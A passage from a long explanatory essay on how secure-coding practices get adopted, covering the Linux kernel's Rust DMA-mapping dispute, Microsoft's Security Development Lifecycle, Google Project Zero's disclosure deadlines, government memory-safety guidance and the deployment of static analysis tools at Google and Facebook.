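Hellwig replied only, "No rust code in kernel/dma, please". Corbet (2025) noted in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping* that Janulgue hadn't put any there. When the developers pressed him, Hellwig told them to keep such wrappers in their own drivers. Danilo Krummrich, who was working on Rust drivers, offered to maintain the wrapper separately. Hellwig refused that too, because he thought any second language would make Linux "impossible to maintain". Krummrich then asked Torvalds or Greg Kroah-Hartman, another very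 senior maintainer, to decide.

To see Hellwig's worry, suppose he wants to add an argument to the function above. Kernel developers who change an internal function normally update all the code that calls it, and he could do that himself for the C drivers. But the Rust wrapper would also stop compiling, and someone who knows Rust would have to fix it. The Rust developers promised to do this, but one of Corbet's readers objected that nobody will release a kernel that doesn't build, so in practice Hellwig's change would have to wait for them. Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, pointed out that a Rust build problem had just delayed a set of changes meant for version 6.14. Kroah-Hartman attributed that to a tooling fault that people had missed over the holidays.

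Changing what the function does could cause more trouble than changing its arguments. If it stopped filling new memory with zeros, for instance, everything would still compile, but drivers that relied on the zeros might fail. Someone would trace the failure to Hellwig's change and complain to the DMA developers. Another reader asked who would volunteer to sort through those reports. Someone replied that such silent changes are rare because they also break C drivers, so good developers avoid them.

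Hellwig's alternative, a separate wrapper in every Rust driver, would also create work, because each change to the DMA layer would mean repairing every wrapper. Corbet thought this was clearly worse for the kernel as a whole. It would have been better for Hellwig, though, because the extra work would have fallen on the people who wanted Rust.

Hellwig gave his fullest argument on 18 February, writing that wrappers would "creep everywhere like a cancer" and divide the kernel into compartments, making it harder to improve as a whole. He had worked on software written in several languages and remembered people constantly rewriting parts from one language into another and back. He also thought that most of the safety problem lay in the existing C code, where maintainers still resisted simple measures such as checking for integer overflows, and that making drivers easier to write would just push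 more work onto overworked core maintainers. His objections did not come from dislike of Rust. He had written a fair amount of it and said he would "love bringing the kernel into a more memory safe world".

Kroah-Hartman agreed that work on old C code had to continue, but saw no reason to write new drivers with faults that Rust could prevent. He expected maintainers to have more time for the remaining problems, such as logic errors and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Gunthorpe suspected that the gain would be small because so much new C code would keep arriving, and asked, in a message that Rostedt quoted, whether someone could count the entirely new drivers. Kroah-Hartman had said that Rust was no silver bullet. Kent Overstreet, another filesystem developer, replied that it "really is a silver bullet", although even he didn't think it would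 solve everything at once.

### Hector Martin's campaign

Hector Martin founded Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's recent computers. He is not Robert Martin, the promoter of test-driven development. His team had written its graphics driver in Rust and maintained it outside the official kernel, which meant extra work with every new release. He was living on donations, which were falling. He joined the DMA discussion only after reading about it on LWN.

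Hector Martin then posted about the dispute on Mastodon, a social network where he had a large following. He also joked there about a private list of frustrating maintainers, the first three of whom had similar names. He later wrote in the LWN thread *There's plenty of blame to go around here* (2025) that the joke was tasteless. On 4 February he wrote to the kernel's mailing list, accusing Hellwig of "sabotaging the project" and describing "saboteur maintainers" who knew they were on the losing side of history. He advised the Rust developers to ignore Hellwig and leave the matter to Torvalds.

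The first people to rebuke him, Simona Vetter and Dave Airlie, supported Rust. They oversaw the kernel's graphics code, where Rust was making the most progress. Vetter wrote that he had behaved like this for years and that she didn't enjoy "getting drenched in gasoline" while trying to put out a fire. Airlie told him that "being toxic on the right side of an argument is still toxic", and said that the Rust and graphics developers were already handling the matter.

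Hector Martin answered on 6 February that he was tired of, among other things, seeing maintainers hold up good work without technical reasons and being ignored when he "politely and calmly" pointed out hostile behaviour on other occasions. If shaming people on social media didn't work, he wanted someone to tell him what did. Torvalds replied that "maybe the problem is you", and that "social media brigading" made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach. Krummrich, who wanted the same code merged, advised calm, consistent technical arguments. Martin replied that technical arguments might get code into the kernel but couldn't fix the way its developers treated people.

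Hector Martin gave up his post as a kernel maintainer the next day and the leadership of Asahi Linux a week later. In *MAINTAINERS: Remove myself*, Martin (2025) objected strongly to the word "brigading", which usually means sending a crowd to harass someone. He had been a victim of that himself, and said he had only voiced criticism. He also wrote that he was driven out more by colleagues who had been friendly in private and then attacked him in public than by open hostility. In *The elephant in the room*, tchernobog (2025) responded to Torvalds's reply by asking why shaming people on a public mailing list was acceptable if shaming them on social media was not. The complaint is fair, since Torvalds's message was itself a public rebuke on a list that many thousands of people read.

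### Torvalds's ruling

Torvalds did not settle the original question in public until 20 February. Hellwig had complained that maintainers would have to deal with Rust, whatever the official policy said. Torvalds answered that the disputed wrapper didn't touch Hellwig's code, and that being in charge of code did not include deciding who could use it. He said nobody had to read or write Rust, and that C developers had a "wall of protection" because the Rust developers would fix their own code when a C interface changed. But he added that maintainers would have a say in how Rust used their code only if they took part in the Rust work.

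This took away Hellwig's veto but did not require him to write any Rust. He was not persuaded, and Leemhuis reported in *Rust DMA dispute in the Linux kernel* that he stepped down from maintaining the DMA layer about four days later, though he kept four other posts and went on contributing about as much as before. Leemhuis, who has followed Linux development for over two decades, thought that such disagreements happen every day inside companies and that this one had caused far more unrest than it deserved.

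In LWN's *Comments on "A change in maintenance for the kernel's DMA-mapping layer"* (2025), which discusses Hellwig's resignation, one commenter claimed that Rust's opponents were making a fuss because they could see that Rust programmers would write drivers much faster. Corbet, who edits LWN, asked the commenter to assume good faith. He wrote that the worried maintainers would probably turn out to be wrong, but that they weren't driven by fear of faster programmers. Hellwig's own experience with Rust supports Corbet's view of their motives. Hellwig did stand to lose some control, however, and Torvalds thought he was really defending that control.

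### The end of the experiment

The kernel's leading maintainers met in December 2025 and agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reported that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year and that millions of Android devices were already running some of it. Kroah-Hartman said drivers in Rust were proving far safer than those in C. He had worried about how they would interact with the core of the kernel, but this had caused far fewer problems than he expected. Airlie, who had rebuked Hector Martin in February, said the graphics developers were about a year away from refusing new drivers written in C.

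The Rust developers seem to have kept their promise about repairs so far, though it takes effort. Ojeda said he had to test the combined code for the next release every day to catch changes that broke the Rust build. Janulgue stopped maintaining the DMA wrapper, but Krummrich made a commit that routed changes to it through the maintainers of the kernel's driver core. This partly answers Hellwig's question about who would do the work. But the harder test of having two languages hasn't come yet, because most Rust code is still at the edges of the kernel. Airlie didn't expect the core to depend on it for another year or two.

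### Did the campaign matter?

Hector Martin's campaign probably did little to get the DMA wrapper accepted. Krummrich had asked for a ruling before Martin heard of the dispute. After the ruling, Krummrich wrote that he had brought Torvalds in to clarify this point. In his message, Torvalds addressed only Hellwig's arguments and did not mention the campaign.

The publicity may still have affected the timing. Torvalds did not publicly answer the request for about three weeks, and by the time he ruled, the argument had become news and a prominent developer had left. Hellwig wrote on 18 February that Torvalds had already told him privately that he would merge Rust code over a maintainer's objection. Torvalds had therefore decided by then, but outsiders don't know when or why. Hector Martin was also right about how the dispute would end. He had said that only Torvalds's decision mattered and that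 the others should carry on without Hellwig's consent, which is more or less what they did.

The backlash hurt Hector Martin much more than it hurt Rust. Airlie and Vetter resented his methods, yet within a year Airlie was close to requiring Rust for new graphics drivers. This is the clearest sign in the dispute that people can reject an advocate and keep the practice. Martin's reputation may also have hurt the colleagues who stayed. In a May 2026 update to *Resigning as Asahi Linux project lead* (2025), he wrote that some kernel developers were avoiding any mention of Asahi Linux and leaving its mailing list out of discussions, even though he had left. But he is describing his opponents, and they may see it differently.

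Hellwig refused before the campaign began, and his reasons would apply to any second language, so the advocates' zeal can't explain his refusal. Rust's success isn't explained very well by politeness, either. Almeida Filho worked on the code for almost four years without running a campaign, and he left exhausted. Hector Martin reported in 2026 that a year of private complaints about abuse had also achieved nothing. However, his goals included changing how the kernel community treats people, which is much harder than getting a patch accepted and which Torvalds's ruling didn't address.

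Rust won in the kernel because its supporters had working code. Maintainers could look at actual drivers, and by Hector Martin's account his team's graphics driver was the first big one written from scratch in Rust for Linux. That driver may well have done more for Rust than anything he posted. Introducing Rust as a trial also helped, because sceptics could let it go ahead without agreeing that Rust would stay. When one maintainer still objected, Torvalds had the authority to overrule him. Projects without someone in that position may find such disputes harder to settle, as Debian's volunteers did when one maintainer announced on his own that APT would require Rust.

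### Fil-C and the charge of absolutism

By 2026 some of Rust's supporters were accusing its critics of zealotry in an argument over Fil-C, a system for compiling existing C and C++ programs so that they stop on an invalid memory access. Fil-C tracks which memory each pointer may reach and manages memory with a garbage collector. Rust catches many of the same errors before the program runs, but it can miss mistakes in unsafe code, so some of Fil-C's supporters say that Rust isn't memory-safe at all.

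In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026) wrote that he had repeatedly seen the claim that anyone who really cared about memory safety would drop Rust and promote Fil-C. He compared this attitude to the fanaticism that people often accuse Rust programmers of. He also cited the developer of Zig, another low-level language, who had described a proposed new way of compiling Zig as "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)".

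Sarnacki's main objection was that Fil-C has its own drawbacks. Programs can run several times slower, they can't be combined with ordinary compiled C libraries, and the garbage collector rules out some uses. He asked readers to choose between preventing 99.9% of the faults in every program and all of the faults in 90% of programs. This comparison, though its numbers are hypothetical, illustrates why a stricter guarantee doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. Programs that can't use Fil-C are often the ones Rust was designed for. Fil-C also turns a dangerous fault into a crash, which is much better than letting an attacker take over, but someone still has to fix the crash, and attackers can sometimes exploit crashes.

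The critics are right that unsafe code can break Rust's guarantees. Rust is still memory-safe in the usual sense of the term, which describes what a language does by default rather than what it makes impossible. Sarnacki's evidence of fanaticism is about as thin as the evidence usually offered against Rust's supporters. He relied on one issue title, his own memory of other discussions and one developer's posts on Twitter, and he admitted that he wasn't sure what Zig's developer believed. He also hoped that Fil-C would succeed, and wanted C projects that could tolerate its overhead to release versions compiled with it.

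## Secure coding under company orders, disclosure deadlines and government guidance

Linus Torvalds overruled a maintainer who objected to Rust, but he never made anyone write it. An employer can order its programmers to change how they work. Outsiders lack that authority, but researchers can publish flaws in a company's software, and governments can give advice or pass laws.

### The Gates memo

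Microsoft used company orders to promote secure coding. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit its products and made some customers reconsider using its web server. That autumn the company paused work on .NET, its new programming platform, to train the staff and look for security faults. Michael Howard, who helped train them, had just co-written a book on secure code. In December he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of the book. Gates had read it by the following Monday, as Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

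On 15 January 2002 Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, emailed every full-time employee. If they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The order was sweeping, but he blamed nobody and praised the staff's earlier work. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which reprinted the memo, was harsher, remarking that Microsoft had needed years of "grinding public humiliation" to make one simple change to its email program.

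In early February, the entire Windows division stopped development, according to SecurityWeek. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reported that 8,500 engineers reviewed existing code instead. Managers had planned for a month, but the review took nearly two. Microsoft spent more than $100 million on security in six months, most of it on this review. The company could afford that because it had just earned over $1.5 billion in one quarter.

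In those years Microsoft also had to bus engineers to its call centre to help with the many calls that followed security incidents. Rogers pointed out that people usually can't see the benefit of prevention. On those calls, the engineers could at least hear what happened without it.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then turned the emergency review into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe its steps:

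1. At the start of a project, the central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known as its "security buddy".
2. During design, the product team draws up a threat model, which lists what attackers might do to each part of the product and how to prevent it.
3. While writing code, programmers follow coding standards, run static analysis and review each other's work. They also use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program malformed input to see what breaks.
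4. During public testing, the team carries out a "security push", another round of reviews and tests that includes old code.
5. Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team conducts a Final Security Review.
6. After release, the team investigates reported faults and looks for ways to prevent similar ones.

The SDL became mandatory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organisations. Howard told eWeek that such software made up about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. Games for very young children were exempt, as long as they didn't weaken the computer they ran on.

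The company paid for yearly security training, a growing central team and its own static analysis tools, while product teams gave up time for reviews. Lipner and Howard thought the benefits outweighed the costs but gave no total for either. They also admitted that the first security pushes had seriously disrupted schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management.

Gates said that Microsoft had issued 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and only 9 for Windows Server 2003 in each product's first 320 days on the market, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004). The 2003 version was the first to go through most of the SDL.

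Microsoft was assessing its own work, though. It issued the bulletins and later rated the older ones for severity. The bulletins also cover only the faults that someone found. Lipner and Howard said it was too early for conclusive claims. Still, the drop is large, and it would be odd to attribute it to attackers losing interest in Windows so soon after Code Red.

### What Microsoft's engineers disliked

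Teams outside Windows often complained that the SDL was too centred on Windows, and the security group adapted it to other products. Threat modelling caused more trouble. The central team considered it the most important part of the SDL, but many engineers found it baffling. Adam Shostack, who was responsible for it, explained why in *The trouble with threat modeling* (2007). Some versions had as many as 11 steps. Security staff used terms like "repudiation" as if everyone knew them, and "sometimes implied they're stupid if they don't". The work often seemed not to be worth the effort, and sometimes it wasn't.

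Few people asked to see a finished threat model, so teams had little reason to keep it up to date. Shostack expected people to do as little of an unrewarding process as they could get away with.

He responded by changing the process. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the four steps it had by then: draw a diagram of how data moves through the product, list the threats, decide what to do about each, and check the result. Engineers had previously been told to "think like an attacker", which meant nothing to many of them, though they were reluctant to admit it. Now they could look up the usual threats for each type of element in the diagram. For a stored log, for example, they would consider whether an attacker could delete the records. Shostack also encouraged teams to open security discussions by asking to see the threat model, which created some peer pressure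 to have a good one.

Howard learned a similar lesson about banning dangerous functions. Microsoft wanted to ban `memcpy`, a C function that copies a given number of bytes, because programmers kept getting the sizes wrong. But there was no good replacement, so the company waited until it had one:

```c
memcpy(name, input, length);
memcpy_s(name, sizeof name, input, length);
```

The first line copies `length` bytes even if `name` is too small to hold them. The second also takes the size of `name` and won't copy more than that. A programmer can still supply the wrong size, but at least has to think about it. In The BlueHat Podcast's *Michael Howard on Secure by Design vs Secure by Default* (2024), Howard said that security people are very good at telling others "your stuff sucks", and that this doesn't help unless they can offer something better.

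These complaints are mostly about effort and fit, with some about condescension. But the accounts of them come from the people who ran the SDL, who were unlikely to hear from everyone who resented it. An engineer who wanted to keep a job at Microsoft couldn't easily publish an essay like Hansson's.

### Project Zero's deadline

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for exploitable faults in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade before it existed, Google's researchers let the company or project responsible for the software decide when to make a fault public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), so the new team attached a 90-day deadline to its reports.

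Suppose Project Zero reported a fault on 1 March under the rules that applied from 2021 until November 2026. The vendor had until 30 May to release a fix. If it released one on 1 May, the team published the technical details on 31 May, giving users 30 days to install the update. If the vendor needed more time and committed to a fix within another 14 days, the team could wait. Otherwise it published on 30 May, even though users had no protection.

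Vendors hated disclosure deadlines at first. In January 2015 Google published a fault in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that attackers rarely exploit privately reported faults but exploit those published before a fix far more often. Google's Project Zero answers that attackers often find the same faults anyway, and that one of its reports usually covers only part of what a working attack needs.

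Status may also have contributed to the backlash. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft of forcing a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when the company dominated the security business.

The anger had some effect. From 13 February 2015 Project Zero offered the 14-day grace period, giving the example of a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline. Vendors gained some flexibility over timing, but Google still decided when to publish.

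### Did the deadline work?

As of July 2025, vendors had met the deadline or its extension for 96.9% of the 1,927 faults reported since the grace period began. But they had fixed only 1,629 of them, or about 85%, within the original 90 days. Google (2015) also put the figure at 85% in February 2015, but it counted only the 154 bugs that had been fixed, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Even so, most of the rise from 85% to 96.9% seems to come from the extra 14 days that vendors had asked for.

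The speed of the fixes is better evidence. Schoen (2022) found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and missed only one deadline in 2021. Microsoft, which had protested loudly, missed 4 of 80 deadlines between 2019 and 2021 and needed the grace period for 15 others. Oracle missed 4 of 7. Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the team's choice of targets might explain some of the change.

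Project Zero's disclosure deadlines are still the strongest case that unwelcome pressure can work. Google's researchers had tried the polite approach for years, and fixes came much more slowly. Project Zero made this comparison itself and published no exact figures for the earlier period, but a drop from "over six months" for many fixes to under two months on average is hard to attribute entirely to better engineering.

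Some of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors were putting its reports ahead of those without a deadline, which might have been more serious. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* that the team also worried that some companies were "papering over the cracks" with hasty fixes. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before disclosing a flaw, even when a fix came early, to give vendors time to fix it properly and get the update to users.

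### Shorter deadlines and volunteer maintainers

In July 2025 the team began announcing faults within about a week of reporting them, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) conceded that this might bring some vendors "unwelcome noise and attention". The main aim was to alert companies that build the faulty software into their own products and have to pass on the fix.

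Project Zero then changed its policy much more because of AI. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that attackers could now work out a fault from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details for 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero was also finding several faults a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and no longer had time to negotiate over each one. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero now publishes the details of a fault after 90 days, whether or not there is a fix. It plans to cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

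Thirty days will be hard for many vendors. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from 2026 as of 3 November, and only 19 of them had taken 30 days or less, though vendors had no strong reason to hurry because their limit was 90 days. Another six reports were overdue. Five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, so Google was applying the rule to itself but not always meeting it.

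Shepherd (2026) reported in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the new limits will also apply to open-source maintainers. Some maintainers were already angry. FFmpeg, free software for playing and converting video, depends heavily on volunteers. In August 2025 one of its developers, Michael (2025), told the project's mailing list in *fuzzer and security issues* that a late release was partly due to a "continuous stream of security issues". Some of the reports came from Big Sleep, Google's AI tool for finding faults.

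Big Sleep then reported a bug in code for decoding video from a 1995 computer game. The maintainers called the report "CVE slop", after the catalogue in which researchers list vulnerabilities. They asked why a trillion-dollar company was searching volunteers' code without supplying fixes, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended publication as a public good in TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting, now asks where the funding is*. He has a point, because attackers can use AI to search the same code. But the maintainers mainly wanted patches or money, so a friendlier email would not have met their request.

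### Government advice on memory safety

In November 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that organisations consider moving from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible. The White House made a similar appeal in February 2024, in *Back to the Building Blocks*. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked companies with existing products in memory-unsafe languages to publish, by 1 January 2026, a plan for removing memory-safety faults, starting with the most exposed code. Products due to lose support before 2030 were exempt.

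Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, replied to the NSA within weeks in a paper for the committee that standardises the language. He objected that the agency had lumped C++ together with C, ignoring decades of improvements, and had treated safety as only memory safety. He made similar complaints about the White House report. Pride in C++ obviously influenced his response, but he also agreed that the committee had to take safety seriously, and he had been promoting safer ways of writing C++ for years before the NSA's advice.

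He preferred "profiles", sets of rules that a programmer can switch on and the compiler then enforces. One profile might forbid calculating memory addresses by hand. Programmers could apply profiles to existing code gradually. Sean Baxter proposed a stricter alternative called Safe C++, which would have added ownership rules like Rust's. It offered much stronger guarantees, but programmers would have had to rewrite old code to benefit from them.

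In November 2024 the committee's safety group held a poll on which approach to prioritise. Nineteen people chose profiles, 9 chose Safe C++, 11 wanted both and 6 were neutral. Baxter later stopped work on his proposal. Profiles weren't included in C++26, the next version of the standard, either, but it added optional checks to the standard library that can stop a program when it reads past the end of a list. Official pressure probably gave this work some urgency, though C++ also faced competition from Rust.

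Meeting CISA's deadline was voluntary, so a company that had published no plan by 2 January 2026 faced no penalty. A published plan wouldn't prove much, since a company can write one without changing any code.

The European Union adopted a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024. It covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a fault in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, they will have to ship products without known exploitable faults, make them secure by default and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

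The Act doesn't require any particular programming language, so a company can keep its C++ code if it can make the product secure. The Act is also more lenient toward volunteers than Project Zero is. It doesn't cover open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

### Cost, exceptions and checking

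Microsoft paid its own engineers to do the work it ordered, and it delayed its own products. Google pays for finding faults but leaves vendors to fix them at their own expense. That annoyed Microsoft, which had the staff to cope, and it is a much bigger problem for FFmpeg. The US agencies asked companies to plan expensive rewrites without offering to pay for them, but companies could ignore the request. This may be why the loudest reply came from the creator of C++, whose language the agencies had criticised, though companies also had less reason to complain in public.

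Exceptions don't explain the results very well. Microsoft and Project Zero both got results, but Microsoft exempted low-risk products and adapted the SDL when teams complained, while Project Zero has granted exceptions only five times in 12 years. CISA exempted products near the end of their lives, yet its request was the weakest of the three.

Checking seems to matter more. Microsoft's central team reviewed products before release, and a Project Zero researcher can test whether a fix works, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is following a memory-safety plan. Even inside Microsoft, teams let their threat models go out of date when nobody asked to see them. The quality of a fix is harder to check, though, and vendors under Project Zero's deadline sometimes rushed out poor ones.

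## What deployment records show about static analysis and Rust

Microsoft required static analysis in its development process. Google's management has typically not required it, so the engineers who built analysis tools there had to persuade other engineers to use them. They failed three times before they succeeded. These failures are easier to explain than a quarrel on a mailing list because such tools record what developers did about each warning.

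### How an analyser finds a fault

An analyser works out which routes a program could take through its source code and looks for one that ends in a mistake. Coverity (2011), a company that sold such a tool, used an example much like this in a presentation:

```c
char *p;
if (x == 0)
    p = find_name();
else
    p = 0;

if (x != 0)
    first = *p;
```

The variable `p` is a pointer, which holds a memory address, or 0 if it points to nothing. The expression `*p` reads the value at that address, and the program usually crashes if `p` is 0. The analyser checks both outcomes of each test. If `x` is 5, for instance, the first test fails and `p` becomes 0. The second test then succeeds and the program reads `*p`, so the analyser reports a fault and lists the steps that lead to it.

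Suppose the second test were also `x == 0`, and `find_name` always found a name. The program would read `*p` only when `p` held a valid address. But an analyser that treated the two tests as unrelated would still consider a path that takes the `else` branch and then passes the second test, and would warn about a crash that can't happen.

Tracking `x` prevents this false alarm. Tracking it is easy in eight lines, but thirty unrelated tests in a row allow more than a billion routes through the code, so analysers take shortcuts. Some miss real faults and others raise false alarms, and reducing one problem usually makes the other worse. The analyser also has no access to facts outside the code, such as that a particular file is never empty.

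### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs is a free analyser for Java, created by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how a small Google team called BugBot worked with Pugh to try to get the company's programmers to use it. In 2006 the team began running FindBugs every night on all of Google's Java code and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, which was outside their usual work and mixed new warnings with old ones.

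The BugBot team then reviewed the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. This took too much work to sustain on a large scale.

Finally, the team had FindBugs post its warnings as comments on each change a programmer sent for review. Too many of the comments weren't worth acting on, and some presented old faults as new, so developers stopped trusting them. Each developer could also hide warnings, so two people working on the same code saw different lists. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) mentions developers who gave up on a tool after discovering that teammates were still adding the faults it warned about. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review software. In 2014 only 35 developers ran FindBugs themselves, and 20 ran it just once.

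FindBugs was free, found real bugs and was promoted politely, but the promotion still failed. Engineers ignored the tool more than they opposed it, and nobody seems to have shamed anyone, so none of this looks like backlash.

### One week in May 2009

Google's engineers were willing to try FindBugs. In May 2009 hundreds of them took part in a company-wide "Fixit" week devoted to the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640.

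The share of these warnings that were effective false positives depends on what counts as positive action:

- If only a fix counts, 3,314 of the 3,954 reviewed warnings were effective false positives, or 84%.
- If a bug report is enough, the number falls to 2,208, or 56%.

The other 5,519 warnings don't enter into either calculation, because the engineers never got to them.

Both rates are very poor, yet the engineers thought most of FindBugs's warnings were right. According to slides by Pugh (2012), they made about 8,000 assessments of some 4,000 warnings, and in at least 81% of the assessments they said that Google must or should fix the problem. Judging by these opinions, fewer than one warning in five was a false alarm, but the engineers left more than four in five unfixed. Asking only for their opinions would have suggested that the tool was a great success.

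The 84% is probably somewhat too high. Pugh also reported that more than 1,500 warnings disappeared within several days, so engineers may have repaired some code without recording the fix in a bug report. If all of those warnings were among the ones reviewed, the rate would be about 62%. Engineers may also have fixed other faults after the week ended.

Pugh gave a good reason for leaving many of the faults alone. They weren't causing problems in production. Testing and users' complaints had presumably already exposed most of the faults that did, and changing code that works can introduce a new bug. Google wasn't unusual in this. Kim and Ernst (2007), in *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, tracked warnings from FindBugs and two similar tools in three Java programs. Bug fixes removed only 6% to 9% of the warnings over one to four years of development.

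### Repairing the code before enforcing the rule

Google's C++ engineers had meanwhile found a method that worked. They added a check for a fault to the compiler, ran it on all of the company's code and fixed every existing case. Then they made the fault a compiler error, so code containing it would no longer build. They didn't use compiler warnings because they had found that developers ignored them.

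Another team copied the method for Java in a tool called Error Prone. Its first check caught the mistake in the second of these lines:

```java
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);
```

The function stops the program if its first argument is missing and uses the second as the error message. With the arguments swapped, it checks the message, which is always there, so a missing `uid` never triggers the error.

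When the Error Prone team wants to make a check a compiler error, its software finds the existing faults and writes the fixes. Another tool splits the fixes into small changes that each affect one project, tests them, and sends them to the programmers who own the code. The team turns on the error only after the owners have approved the changes. The check must be easy to understand and must concern correctness rather than style, and the faults it finds must be easy to fix. The team also allows no effective false positives, because each one would stop somebody's work for no reason.

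Google surveyed developers who had received such repairs and found that 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative, complaining of busywork. Google didn't say how many people answered, but even if unhappy developers were less likely to reply, the reaction was mild given that strangers had rewritten their code.

A compiler error is about as compulsory as the hated seat-belt interlock of 1974, which bothered even careful drivers. The survey covered the repairs, not the errors, so it doesn't directly show how developers felt about the compulsion. But in a related survey, developers said 74% of the faults that had stopped their builds were real problems, compared with 21% of those in code they had already submitted. Programmers may well put up with compulsion if, unlike the interlock, it rarely interrupts them without good reason, and if someone else has already done the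 tedious part.

Few organisations can copy all of this. Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository, builds it with one system, and lets any engineer propose changes to any part of it. An outsider promoting a practice usually can't do the work of adopting it for everyone. The argument over APT would probably have gone differently if Julian Andres Klode had been able to supply a working Rust compiler for every Debian port when he set his deadline.

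### Warnings during code review

Many serious faults don't qualify for a compiler error, often because repairing them takes judgement. Google shows these faults to developers during code review through a platform called Tricorder. Its designers wanted developers to use it "without prompting from a small group of advocates or management" (Sadowski et al., 2015).

Google's Tricorder limits effective false positives to 10%, a number that one of its designers admits choosing somewhat arbitrarily. Most warnings appear only on lines the programmer has just changed, and many include a fix the programmer can apply directly. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning. Either the reviewer or the programmer can click "Not useful", which sends a bug report to the people responsible for the check. If a check gets too many "Not useful" clicks, Google turns it off until its developers improve it.

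By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and programmers were applying about 3,000 automatic repairs a day. "Not useful" received only about 250 clicks a day. Google's book on its engineering practices puts the overall effective false positive rate at just below 5%, which is roughly the share of "Not useful" clicks among the two kinds of click (250 out of 5,250).

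Google hasn't published the two rates on the same basis, however, so they don't show a fall from 84% to 5%. Tricorder was already producing about 93,000 results a day in 2015, so most probably received no click of either kind. If the 5% rate is based on clicks, it excludes warnings that developers silently ignored, whereas the Fixit figures include those as rejections. Tricorder was still clearly far more successful than FindBugs.

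The complaints were often more useful than the rates. One check warned programmers when they passed too many values to a function that inserts values into text. About once a week someone reported that the warning was wrong, but it was always right, because the function recognises only the placeholder `%s` and these programmers had used others. The team stopped these reports by adding this explanation to the warning, without making the check less strict or the wording more polite.

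Google also removed the settings that let each programmer hide warnings, and users immediately complained about annoying results. The Tricorder team asked what was annoying them instead of restoring the settings, and found that the C++ checker was also running on files in a different language, Objective-C. The team fixed that and turned off a checker for web pages that was rarely right. Complaints then fell sharply, which suggests that users had mainly resented the bad warnings rather than the loss of choice.

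Some teams later asked for checks that would block their own changes. Engineers outside the Tricorder team had contributed 125 of the tool's 146 analysers by 2018, and 162 people had written checks for Error Prone, often after tracking down a bug of their own. Engineers probably accept a rule more easily from a colleague who has just dealt with the bug it catches than from a safety department, but Google didn't test this.

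### The same analysis at two different moments

Facebook unintentionally ran something close to an experiment with Infer, an analyser that can trace a fault through many functions and files. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Infer at first ran overnight on the company's whole Android codebase. Its makers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them, but almost none of the developers acted. When the makers had Infer comment on changes during code review instead, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues. The analysis and its false positive rate, which the makers believed was below 20%, were the same in both deployments.

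The result amazed Infer's makers but not the developers, who explained that dealing with an unexpected report means putting aside one problem and thinking their way into another. During code review, they are already thinking about the code in question. The overnight reports had also often gone to people whose current work had nothing to do with the fault. Developers in interview studies give similar reasons for not using static analysis tools.

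The faults changed along with the timing. The overnight list contained faults in code that had already been accepted, while the review comments concerned faults the developer was about to introduce, which are easier to fix and less likely to be harmless. The sample of 20 to 30 issues is also small, but a jump from almost nothing to over 70% is much too large to be luck, and Facebook achieved it without changing how anyone talked to the developers about safety.

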